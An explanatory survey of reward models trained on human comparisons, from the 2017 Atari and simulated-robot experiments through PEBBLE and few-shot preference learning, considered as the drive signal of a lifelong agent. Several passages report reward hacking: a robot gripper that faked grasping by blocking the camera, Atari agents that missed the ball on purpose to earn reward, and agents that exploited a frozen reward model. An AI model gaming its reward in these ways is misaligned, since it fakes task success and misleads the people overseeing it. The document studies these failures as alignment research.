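# Reward models learned from human preferences as the drive signal of a lifelong reinforcement learner

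## What a drive signal is and where a preference model would fit

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error. At each moment it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually comes to favor actions that bring more reward. The reward is easy to define in chess, where a win can be plus one and a loss minus one, but nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from a machine.

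One way around this is to learn the reward from people. In 2017, researchers showed human raters pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, asked which was better, and trained a network, the reward model, to output rewards consistent with their answers. Agents trained on these rewards learned Atari games and simulated movement, but each agent had only one task and its training eventually ended. It is an open question whether such a reward could also be the drive signal of a far more general agent, meaning the source of its motivation for as long as it runs.

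### Reward and value

A household robot that a family keeps for thirty years might receive a reward of 20 points for a folded load of laundry, 1 point for a wiped counter and minus 50 for a fall on the stairs. Each reward concerns what is happening at that moment, and the robot learns from it and continues with its work.

The value function is the robot's learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. For an agent that never stops, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the quantity it estimates:

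$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $t$ steps from now. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible futures, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a step lasts a minute, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the robot has battery left for one job. Wiping the counter gives a reward of 1 immediately. Folding the laundry gives nothing for ten minutes and then a reward of 20, so its value now is 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7. An agent that maximizes value would therefore fold the laundry, even though wiping the counter gives more immediate reward. At this discount, a reward an hour away counts for only about 0.2% of its original size. For next year's rewards to matter to the robot's choices, $\gamma$ has to be extremely close to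 1, and those choices then depend almost entirely on predicted rewards.

A planning agent uses its value function to choose between plans because a plan it has not carried out has not earned any reward yet. Some designs can also apply the reward function to imagined outcomes, but only as far ahead as they can usefully imagine, and beyond that they also need a learned estimate. So a change in the reward does not change behavior immediately. If the family starts to penalize vacuuming after nine at night, the robot will keep rating late vacuuming highly until a few evenings of penalties have corrected its estimate.

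### How the agent chooses and learns

The standard name for the arrangement that matters most here is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The "model" is the world model, the agent's learned picture of how things are and what follows from what. The critic is the value function. The actor generates candidate actions or plans. In the robot the parts work together roughly like this:

1. The actor generates a plan, such as carrying the full laundry basket downstairs in one trip.
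2. The world model predicts what would follow. The basket will block the camera on the stairs.
3. The critic puts a number on that prediction. If the number is low, the robot drops the plan and the actor generates another. If it is high, the robot acts.
4. Something happens, and a reward arrives. The robot computes the prediction error, $\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$: the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the new situation $s'$, minus the value the critic had put on the old one.
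5. The error corrects the critic and makes the actor more or less likely to generate such plans again. The world model learns separately, by comparing what it predicted with what the sensors picked up.

Suppose the critic had valued the trip at 7, but the robot fell and received a reward of minus 50, with no later reward expected. The error is minus 57, so the critic will give the one-trip plan a lower score next time.

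External reward enters this loop only at the fourth step, but everything the robot comes to seek traces back to it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). With a reward of +1 for winning, AlphaZero becomes superhuman at Othello. With the signs swapped, the same code becomes superhuman at the different game of trying to lose. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

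### Learning without an end

A robot that spends thirty years with one family cannot do all its learning at the factory, because children arrive, somebody develops an allergy, and the family buys appliances that did not exist when the robot was built. Researchers call the study of such agents continual or lifelong reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues describe its subject as an agent that keeps and extends its competence over a stream of changing tasks without starting over. They add that the terms are used loosely, with "lifelong" tending to go with quick adaptation to new tasks and "continual" with not forgetting old ones. A lifelong learner in the strict sense never stops updating itself and has no separate training phase.

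In the survey's most general definition, every part of the problem can change over time, including the reward function. Experiments seldom include that much change. Benchmarks usually divide the stream into separate tasks and vary only a few parts between them, so published results cover much less change than a learner would face over thirty years in a house.

In the transcript of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that the "continual" in "continual learning" is redundant because all learning is continual. He considers large language models the odd case because their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay fixed while people use them. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, allows for exceptions, such as the coding tool Cursor, whose makers update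 its autocomplete model with batches of data from many users.

Continual learning also affects how much the reward matters. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes argues that programmers can choose an agent's "childhood environment" but not the world it later works in. Byrnes predicts that after long enough in that world, the agent will have developed habits that suit its reward function and surroundings, and its childhood will hardly matter. Byrnes supports this by analogy with grown children who live in a distant city. Nobody has built such an agent, but if the prediction is right, the reward is one of the few design choices with a lasting influence.

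### The brain as a template

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the same kinds of learning algorithms as the human brain. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The parts of the learning subsystem start life producing useless output and become capable through experience. They make up more than 90 percent of the brain, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and contain the world model, actor and critic. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate, and one of its jobs is to issue rewards.

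An innate drive is a reward built in before any learning, such as pain being bad or eating when hungry being good. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified comparison, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the fall and a human's rewards high social status, so two vaguely similar learning systems end up doing very different things. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have the same division between learning and steering subsystems, with programmers writing the steering subsystem. Its source code would contain a "reward function slot", which they could fill with anything they liked.

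They are limited in what they can usefully put there, because the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts. The mouse genome can wire an innate detector for an expanding dark blob overhead to an innate escape reaction. A genome cannot do the same for learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent them. Similarly, the robot's programmers can write code that registers a low battery, a collision, or perhaps the sound of breaking china, but not code that registers when a grandmother feels patronized.

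A reward model could fill that gap by supplying the drive signal. It is a trained network that takes in a record of behavior and outputs a number reflecting human judgment. In his table of possible ingredients for a steering subsystem, Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but notes that no one knows how to implement it. A reward learned from preferences is an attempt to approximate that drive.

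Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain is a reinforcement learner. Replying to a reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes called the claim that it is "definitely controversial" and attributed much of the dispute to definitions. The brain is not a reinforcement learner if the term covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that label, but it is one if the term covers anything that tends to repeat what was rewarded.

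But some of the dispute is about evidence. Many neuroscientists read the firing of dopamine neurons as a prediction error like the $\delta$ above. The review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but "much controversy" over how the brain computes them. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) point out that some predictions of the leading theory conflict with experiments, and propose another theory. Opponents of learning from scratch include most evolutionary psychologists, who hold that evolution built specialized modules into the cortex.

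The drive-signal question is about an agent with a reward slot and a learned critic, which engineers can build whether or not the brain works that way. If the brain works differently, we lose only the argument from biology that such an agent would reach general intelligence.

### Who expects such agents

No brain-like AGI exists. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, which get much of their ability from learning to predict human text. Byrnes counts himself, Sutton, David Silver and Yann LeCun among a small group of researchers who expect the field to return to reinforcement-learning agents.

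Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI, and regards language models as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

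LeCun fits awkwardly in the group, but he qualifies on Byrnes's broad definition. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) complained that reinforcement learning "requires insane amounts of trials", but the same slides describe animal and human behavior as driven by objectives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an architecture in which a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" computes the agent's current discomfort and a trainable critic predicts that cost in the future. With the signs flipped, the intrinsic cost is a reward and the critic's prediction is a value.

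The argument for this bet is far from conclusive. Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers of the post objected that the person already has years of everyday experience, and that a century of road design has suited the task to human drivers. The two camps also overlap more than the argument suggests, since developers of language models now use a good deal of reinforcement learning. Byrnes tentatively guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could be more or less.

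### Three ways in for human preferences

The most direct option is to use the reward model's output as the reward. A household robot would then learn, in year thirty as in year one, from the model's estimate of how much people would like what it does.

Preferences could instead be one of several innate drives, with the total reward a weighted sum of the reward model's output and built-in terms for drives such as curiosity and damage. The weights then matter a lot, because if the reward model contributes −0.5 for opening the door of a room where a child is asleep and curiosity contributes +0.8, the robot opens the door. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that an agent that knows nothing yet needs a curiosity drive to get started, though its designers could probably switch it off later. A design meant to run on preferences alone may therefore have to start as a mixture.

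People could instead use their comparisons only during an early period, to shape the agent's goals, and then restrict further change to those goals. The robot would still learn how the new dishwasher works. It would have no ongoing reward that could change its goals, but the family couldn't easily revise them either.

In the first option, an agent learns throughout its existence to maximize the discounted sum of $\hat r$, the output of a reward model fitted to people's choices between clips. The agent's critic, actor and world model keep changing. $\hat r$ also changes if people keep supplying comparisons, but stays fixed if they have stopped. The question is whether the plans that the critic rates highest will remain, over decades, plans that those people would choose if they understood them.

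That can fail in two ways, which Byrnes separates in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026). Outer alignment means that the reward matches what the designers intended. It fails if the robot earns a high $\hat r$ by pushing the toys behind the sofa, where no clip shows them. Inner alignment means that the value function matches the reward. It fails if $\hat r$ would fall when the robot wakes a new baby, but a value function learned before the birth still rates the morning vacuuming highly. More experience tends to fix the inner failure, provided the household can tolerate the mistakes made along the way. It doesn't fix the outer failure, because a more accurate value function only makes the robot better at earning reward by hiding the toys.

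## How agents learned Atari games and simulated movement from human comparisons

### Before deep networks

People trained agents with approval and disapproval well before 2017, though on much smaller problems. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched a program play Tetris and rated its moves. The program built a model of those ratings and chose the move with the highest predicted rating. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs without a trainer.

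This model served as a value function. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer has already considered where a move leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up future approval. It takes the action with the highest predicted immediate approval. The agent learns quickly this way, but it accounts for later consequences only as far as its trainer does. Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so a move that once earned praise later earns less.

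Comparisons depend less on a fixed standard, since a person only has to say which of two behaviors is better. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tried this with a robot in a maze and with a pair of interacting robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They were interested in robot swarms, where an engineer knows what the swarm should do but not what to reward in a single robot.

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, showed a judge one complete run at a time and asked whether it beat the best run so far. They scored each run with a weighted sum of the fractions of time the agent spent in each of a set of situations. After about 15 answers, the agent matched a method that had started from an expert's demonstration on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug. The judge was a program, which in the car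 problem chose the run that reached the hilltop sooner.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* replaced complete runs with short clips, which are easier to judge. On the hill-climbing car, 50 carefully chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones. But both clips in a pair had to start from the same situation, so the method needed a simulator that could be set to any situation. Here too, a program stood in for the human. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues added a model of the judge's mistakes and used the method to program a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

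All these problems were small enough to describe with a short list of numbers. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) credit deep networks with removing that limit. A deep network can work from raw images. In the Atari experiments, it received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers, and nobody had to choose beforehand which ones mattered. A second network could learn a reward from the same pixels.

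Deep networks can also need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game well, which is more than any person could watch and evaluate.

### Acting, asking and fitting

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind reduced the amount of human feedback needed by putting a reward model between the person and the agent. The person answers a few thousand questions at most. The reward model generalizes from the answers and supplies a reward at every step, including steps that no person sees. The method consists of three processes that run at the same time without waiting for one another.

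In one process, the agent plays the game, the reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total score. Christiano and colleagues picked algorithms that cope fairly well with a reward that changes during training. For Atari they used A2C, an actor-critic method, and for the simulated robots they used TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Neither algorithm uses a world model, so the agents learned from past experience and never compared plans by predicting their outcomes.

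Meanwhile, software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's play and shows them to a rater, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The two clips usually start from different situations, unlike those of 2012. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task, and the Atari raters first had to play the game for five minutes. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average.

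The people comparing clips were told to pick the one "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw and ignoring how the agent had got there. They were not supposed to favor a clip because it came from a later level or showed more lives remaining. Christiano and colleagues were therefore asking people to judge reward and leaving the agent's critic to estimate value, whereas the Tetris trainers had supplied something closer to value. This is why the output of a model trained on these comparisons could, at least in principle, serve as the reward signal in a brain-like agent.

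The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model back to the agent. In the Atari experiments it used only the latest 3,000 answers, so that the many old judgments about clumsy early play would not outweigh the new ones.

### From choices to numbers

A rater never gives a number, so the method needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Here the clips are the players, and a clip's rating is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over its steps:

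$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$. On the right, $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ of a clip and $a_t$ is the action it took. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in one clip and 2 in the other, the formula gives $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or a 73% chance that the rater picks the clip with the higher total.

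Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy loss over the database $\mathcal D$ of answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\mathcal D}\big(\mu_1\log p+\mu_2\log(1-p)\big)$$

For each pair of clips, $p$ is the probability from the formula above that the rater prefers the first one. The pair $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ records the rater's actual answer as (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. The software discards "can't tell" answers. If the rater picks the clip with the total of 3, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the other clip, the loss is 1.31, and training will push the two totals toward each other and perhaps past each other.

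Each comparison records which clip a person preferred, but not which moment in the clip was the reason. Over thousands of comparisons, frames in which an enemy ship explodes keep appearing in the preferred clips, and the loss falls if the network assigns reward to those frames.

People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%. This allowance matters little for similar clips but a lot for very different ones. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula makes the choice practically certain, and a single slip adds a loss of 10. With the allowance, the loss is about 3, so one slip distorts the model less. Akrour and colleagues had assumed in 2014 that mistakes disappear once the difference is large enough, but Christiano and colleagues thought that people keep making some mistakes however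 obvious the answer is.

The formula uses only the difference between totals. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so the comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the reward to have an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation (1 for the robots, 0.05 for Atari).

The choice of zero makes no difference to an agent whose life never ends, because adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every plan by the same amount. It would matter to an agent that can end its own episode, which has reason to end it sooner if all rewards are negative and later if they are all positive. The scale of the rewards matters more in mixed designs, where the reward model is one drive among several. In these designs, curiosity may outweigh the penalty for opening a sleeping child's door, and the size of that penalty depends partly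 on the scale an engineer chose, so it doesn't directly measure how much the parents mind.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each model on its own random resample of the comparisons and held some comparisons back to check that it was not just memorizing answers. They then normalized each model's output separately and used the average as the reward.

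The ensemble also helped to choose which pairs the raters compared. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the raters those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The reasoning is that when models fitted to much the same data make different predictions about a pair, the data are not enough to determine which option raters would prefer. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

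### What the agents of 2017 learned

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks that already had a reward, hid that reward from the agent, and measured how much of it the agent earned. In Atari, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. They compared agents trained with human raters to agents trained with a synthetic rater, a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward, and to agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

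The eight simulated-robot tasks included making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant" travel to the right, and balancing a pendulum. With 700 human answers per task, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before a success.

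On the simulated ant task, training with feedback from human raters clearly worked better than training with synthetic feedback. The raters were told to prioritize standing upright over speed, which turned out to be a good way to teach walking. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

Atari was harder. People answered 5,500 comparisons for each of the seven games, and the clips they compared covered only about half a percent of the agent's play. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough for the agent to match or nearly match one trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic answers got near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it, though they improved a good deal. Human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly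 worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers.

In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained by human raters did much better than the agent trained on the true score. An agent that steers at random almost never overtakes another car, so the true score gave the agent little to learn from. Human raters tended to favor any progress toward overtaking. In Qbert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained by human raters never got past the first level. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's own account of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly than the paper that in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout, the method "failed to work at all".

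These comparisons rest on few runs. Each curve for the synthetic rater or the true reward averages five runs in the robot tasks and three in Atari, while each curve for human raters is a single run. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the work as a side project, warns in *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper* (2018) that reinforcement learning is so unstable that a result doesn't mean much without several runs of the same task. Small gaps between human and synthetic raters could therefore be luck, though the large gap in Enduro has a plausible explanation.

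The method was ultimately meant to teach behavior for which no reward exists. The best-known example is a backflip by the simulated hopper, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. The agent did so for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this.

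The researchers themselves supplied the comparisons for these three behaviors and judged the results by watching them. Watching can mislead raters, as it did in another test, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene that helped raters judge depth.

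Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic answers. Clips worked better than single frames, and collecting answers only at the start of training gave poor results.

Another of these tests trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of which of two clips was better. On the robot tasks this did much worse than learning from comparisons, although the totals contain more information. This is probably because the size of the reward varies a lot over the course of training, which makes totals harder to predict than comparisons. In Atari, where the experiments reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

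### Adding demonstrations

Before the method was applied to text in work such as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), several of the same researchers tried to fix two of its weaknesses in Atari. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent exploring at random produces clips of similar, aimless behavior, so a rater has little to choose between. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per person per hour.

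To address this, the researchers first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine games of each title. Raters then compared clips of the agent's play, which was already partly competent. Training continued for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps under a fixed reward model, and the researchers then updated the model with any new answers from the raters.

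Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, a version of DQN, which estimates the value of each possible action and learns from a large store of past experience. Stored rewards would have gone out of date as the reward model changed, so the team stored the experience without rewards and used the current reward model to score it each time the agent learned from it.

The experiments covered nine games: six from the 2017 experiments and three in which an agent has to explore a long way before it scores (Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye). Each agent got 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 answers. Results from synthetic answers are averages of three runs, while those from human answers are again single runs. In some experiments, the software also generated extra answers automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's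 as better.

Demonstrations helped most in games that need exploration. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra answers did not help in Hero. In most pairs of clips from such games, the agent scores no points in either clip, so the synthetic rater keeps answering "tie". With demonstrations, agents made progress in all three games. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers beat one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, helped noticeably.

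Adding comparisons improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, although with only about 1,000 answers it did so in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, imitation was hard to beat, and adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the software also generated the automatic answers in favor of the expert.

The scores below are for agents trained with demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic answers and the automatic answers. The last column gives scores for the same kind of agent trained on the game's actual score.

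| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

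Agents trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The agents in the last column had an advantage because they saw the true reward at every step, while the synthetic rater judged less than 1% of the play. Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as superhuman results. In Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations helped the agent make some progress where it had made none, but it still scored less than a tenth of what the expert did.

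The learning algorithm also affected scores, so a low score does not by itself show that the reward model was bad. With synthetic answers and no demonstrations, the DQN agent scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where its 2017 counterpart had scored 0. In BeamRider, the DQN agent scored 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 agent.

The most instructive failure for a lifelong learner came in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air now and then. The agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, so it gained more reward by staying down to shoot enemies than it lost by running out of air. The synthetic rater's answers also didn't show how many more points a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few shots.

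Comparisons in general show which outcome a rater prefers, but not by how much. A rater who sees rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if it happens to get other pairs that link the sizes in between. For a household robot, the answers "folding the laundry is better than wiping the counter" and "leaving the baby alone is better than waking it" look equally strong.

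Agents trained on human comparisons did worse than those trained on synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in BeamRider. This was partly because the raters were careless. They mislabeled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, and Montezuma's Revenge is very sensitive to such errors. But some of the problems came from raters trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by deliberately missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and it got stuck repeating those actions pointlessly.

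The raters in Enduro had done much the same thing in 2017, and there it helped. In both cases people had instructions to judge what happened in the clip but judged in part where it seemed to be heading, which mixed some value into the reward. An agent that adds up rewards over time then gets credit for the same expected success repeatedly, even if it never succeeds. Whether this helps depends on whether the agent can keep repeating the approach without succeeding. That was hard in Enduro, because getting closer to a car usually ends in passing it.

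Ibarz and colleagues also report several ideas that failed. One was to let the reward model share part of its network with the agent, since both have to learn visual features of the same game. Sharing made training unstable, and so did copying the agent's weights into the reward model. This is relevant to brain-like designs, in which the steering subsystem has no direct access to what the learning subsystem has learned. Letting a reward model use the agent's network is an obvious way to give it access to the agent's concepts, but it did not work in this one early attempt.

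### Agents without resets or scores

Both teams hid lost lives and the ends of games from the Atari agents, so each agent experienced one continuous stream, but the game still restarted behind the scenes. An agent that lost its last submarine got another one moments later, and over a run of 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, it could lose as often as it needed to. The raters could also see many deaths and mark them as bad. A household robot that sets fire to the kitchen can't undo the damage by restarting, and the family may never have a clip of a fire to compare with anything. The experiments therefore don't show how well a learned reward covers mistakes that an agent can make only once.

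The Atari experiments also provide little evidence about long-range planning. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and took about 15 steps per second, so a reward one minute away counted for roughly 0.01% of its original size. The reward model therefore had to be right mainly about what was worth doing in the next several seconds. A lifelong agent that plans for next year adds up predicted rewards over a much longer period, so a small constant error in favor of some habit could outweigh everything else in the sum.

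The second gap concerns the true score, which was known in these experiments. The researchers used it to build a synthetic rater that needed no human time, and nearly all the repeated runs depend on one. It also helped them find out why an agent trained on human answers played badly. The reward model may have failed to fit the answers, the agent may have failed to maximize the reward, the raters may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted something other than points. To distinguish these causes, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game's reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and added deliberate mistakes to synthetic answers to see how much harm they did. When they stopped collecting answers and trained new agents on a frozen reward model, they could also use the score to identify agents that had learned to exploit the model.

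A household has no such score. If the family scolds its robot for every broken plate, the robot may become as passive as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge and leave the dishes on the table. The learned reward would look fine because nothing is breaking. The family would have to notice for themselves that the robot had stopped clearing the dishes, and then find a pair of clips that conveys that they want this done.

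## Preference-trained rewards in robotics since 2018

An Atari agent can play for hundreds of hours because simulated games can run faster than real time. A robot arm gathers experience in real time, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Researchers who brought learned rewards into robotics therefore looked for ways to learn more from each recording and each human answer.

### Scoring old experience with a new reward

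In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind reused recordings of robot arms doing other tasks. People watched videos and sketched a curve of how well the robot was doing at each moment. A reward model trained on these sketches then scored all the past recordings, and an agent learned the new task from the scored recordings alone. On real arms, the agents handled rigid and deformable objects, and sometimes outperformed people operating the robot by remote control.

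Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, rescored experience repeatedly while the agent was still collecting it. Their method works like this:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without human input. Its reward in this phase is $\log\lVert s-s_k\rVert$, where $s$ is its current situation and $s_k$ is the $k$-th most similar one in its memory, so it earns more in situations unlike those it has already seen.
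2. A person compares pairs of one-second clips. The software picks pairs for which the current reward model predicts a nearly even choice.
3. The reward model trains on the answers. The software then replaces the reward of every step in the agent's memory with the new model's output, which is known as relabeling.
4. The agent learns from that memory and keeps acting until the next round of questions.

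PEBBLE's exploration phase gives raters behavior to compare from the start. Ibarz and colleagues had used expert demonstrations for this in Atari games. PEBBLE is also a simple mixed design, in which the agent starts with a curiosity drive that human preferences then replace.

Relabeling lets PEBBLE use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience gathered under earlier versions of the policy. PEBBLE therefore needs much less experience than the 2017 method. Ibarz and colleagues had kept stored rewards up to date in a similar way.

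Relabeling would let a household robot change its behavior sooner after its reward changes. Suppose the robot has stored recordings of 300 evenings when it vacuumed after nine, each with a reward of 2, and the family's latest comparisons lead the reward model to output −5 for the same scenes. The software changes all 300 rewards to −5, and the critic can use them to correct its estimate before the next evening. But the robot has to keep its recordings for this, and after thirty years it would have many to rescore.

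With 1,400 answers from a synthetic rater, PEBBLE trained three simulated bodies to run or walk as well as the same reinforcement learning algorithm did with the true reward. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 method, which did not perform as well as its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On the simulated quadruped, relabeling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

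The researchers also acted as raters. They taught the simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned top scores by walking on one leg, while a second walker trained with 200 human answers walked on both legs.

Handling objects took far more feedback. PEBBLE matched the true reward on six simulated manipulation tasks, but Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, point out that it needed 25,000 synthetic answers to learn to open a drawer. They reasoned that most tasks resemble others, so a reward model that has already learned about windows and drawers should need few answers about doors. They therefore trained the reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, using an existing technique called MAML:

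$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla_\psi\sum_i\mathcal L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D_i),\ \mathcal D_i\big)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathcal D_i$ for the comparisons from earlier task $i$, $\mathcal L$ for the usual loss on comparisons, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for step sizes. The inner expression is one small training step on a task. The outer one adjusts the starting weights so that the loss after such a step is low. The resulting model may not fit any of the tasks well yet, but it can adapt quickly to each of them.

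Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six new simulated tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's feedback. Their agents succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. Whenever new answers arrived, they reset the reward model to its pretrained weights and refitted it to all the answers about the new task, which worked better than continuing from the previous fit. They also trained policies with feedback from real users and demonstrated the method on a physical Franka arm. The savings depend on having earlier tasks with known rewards or policies, and on the new task resembling them.

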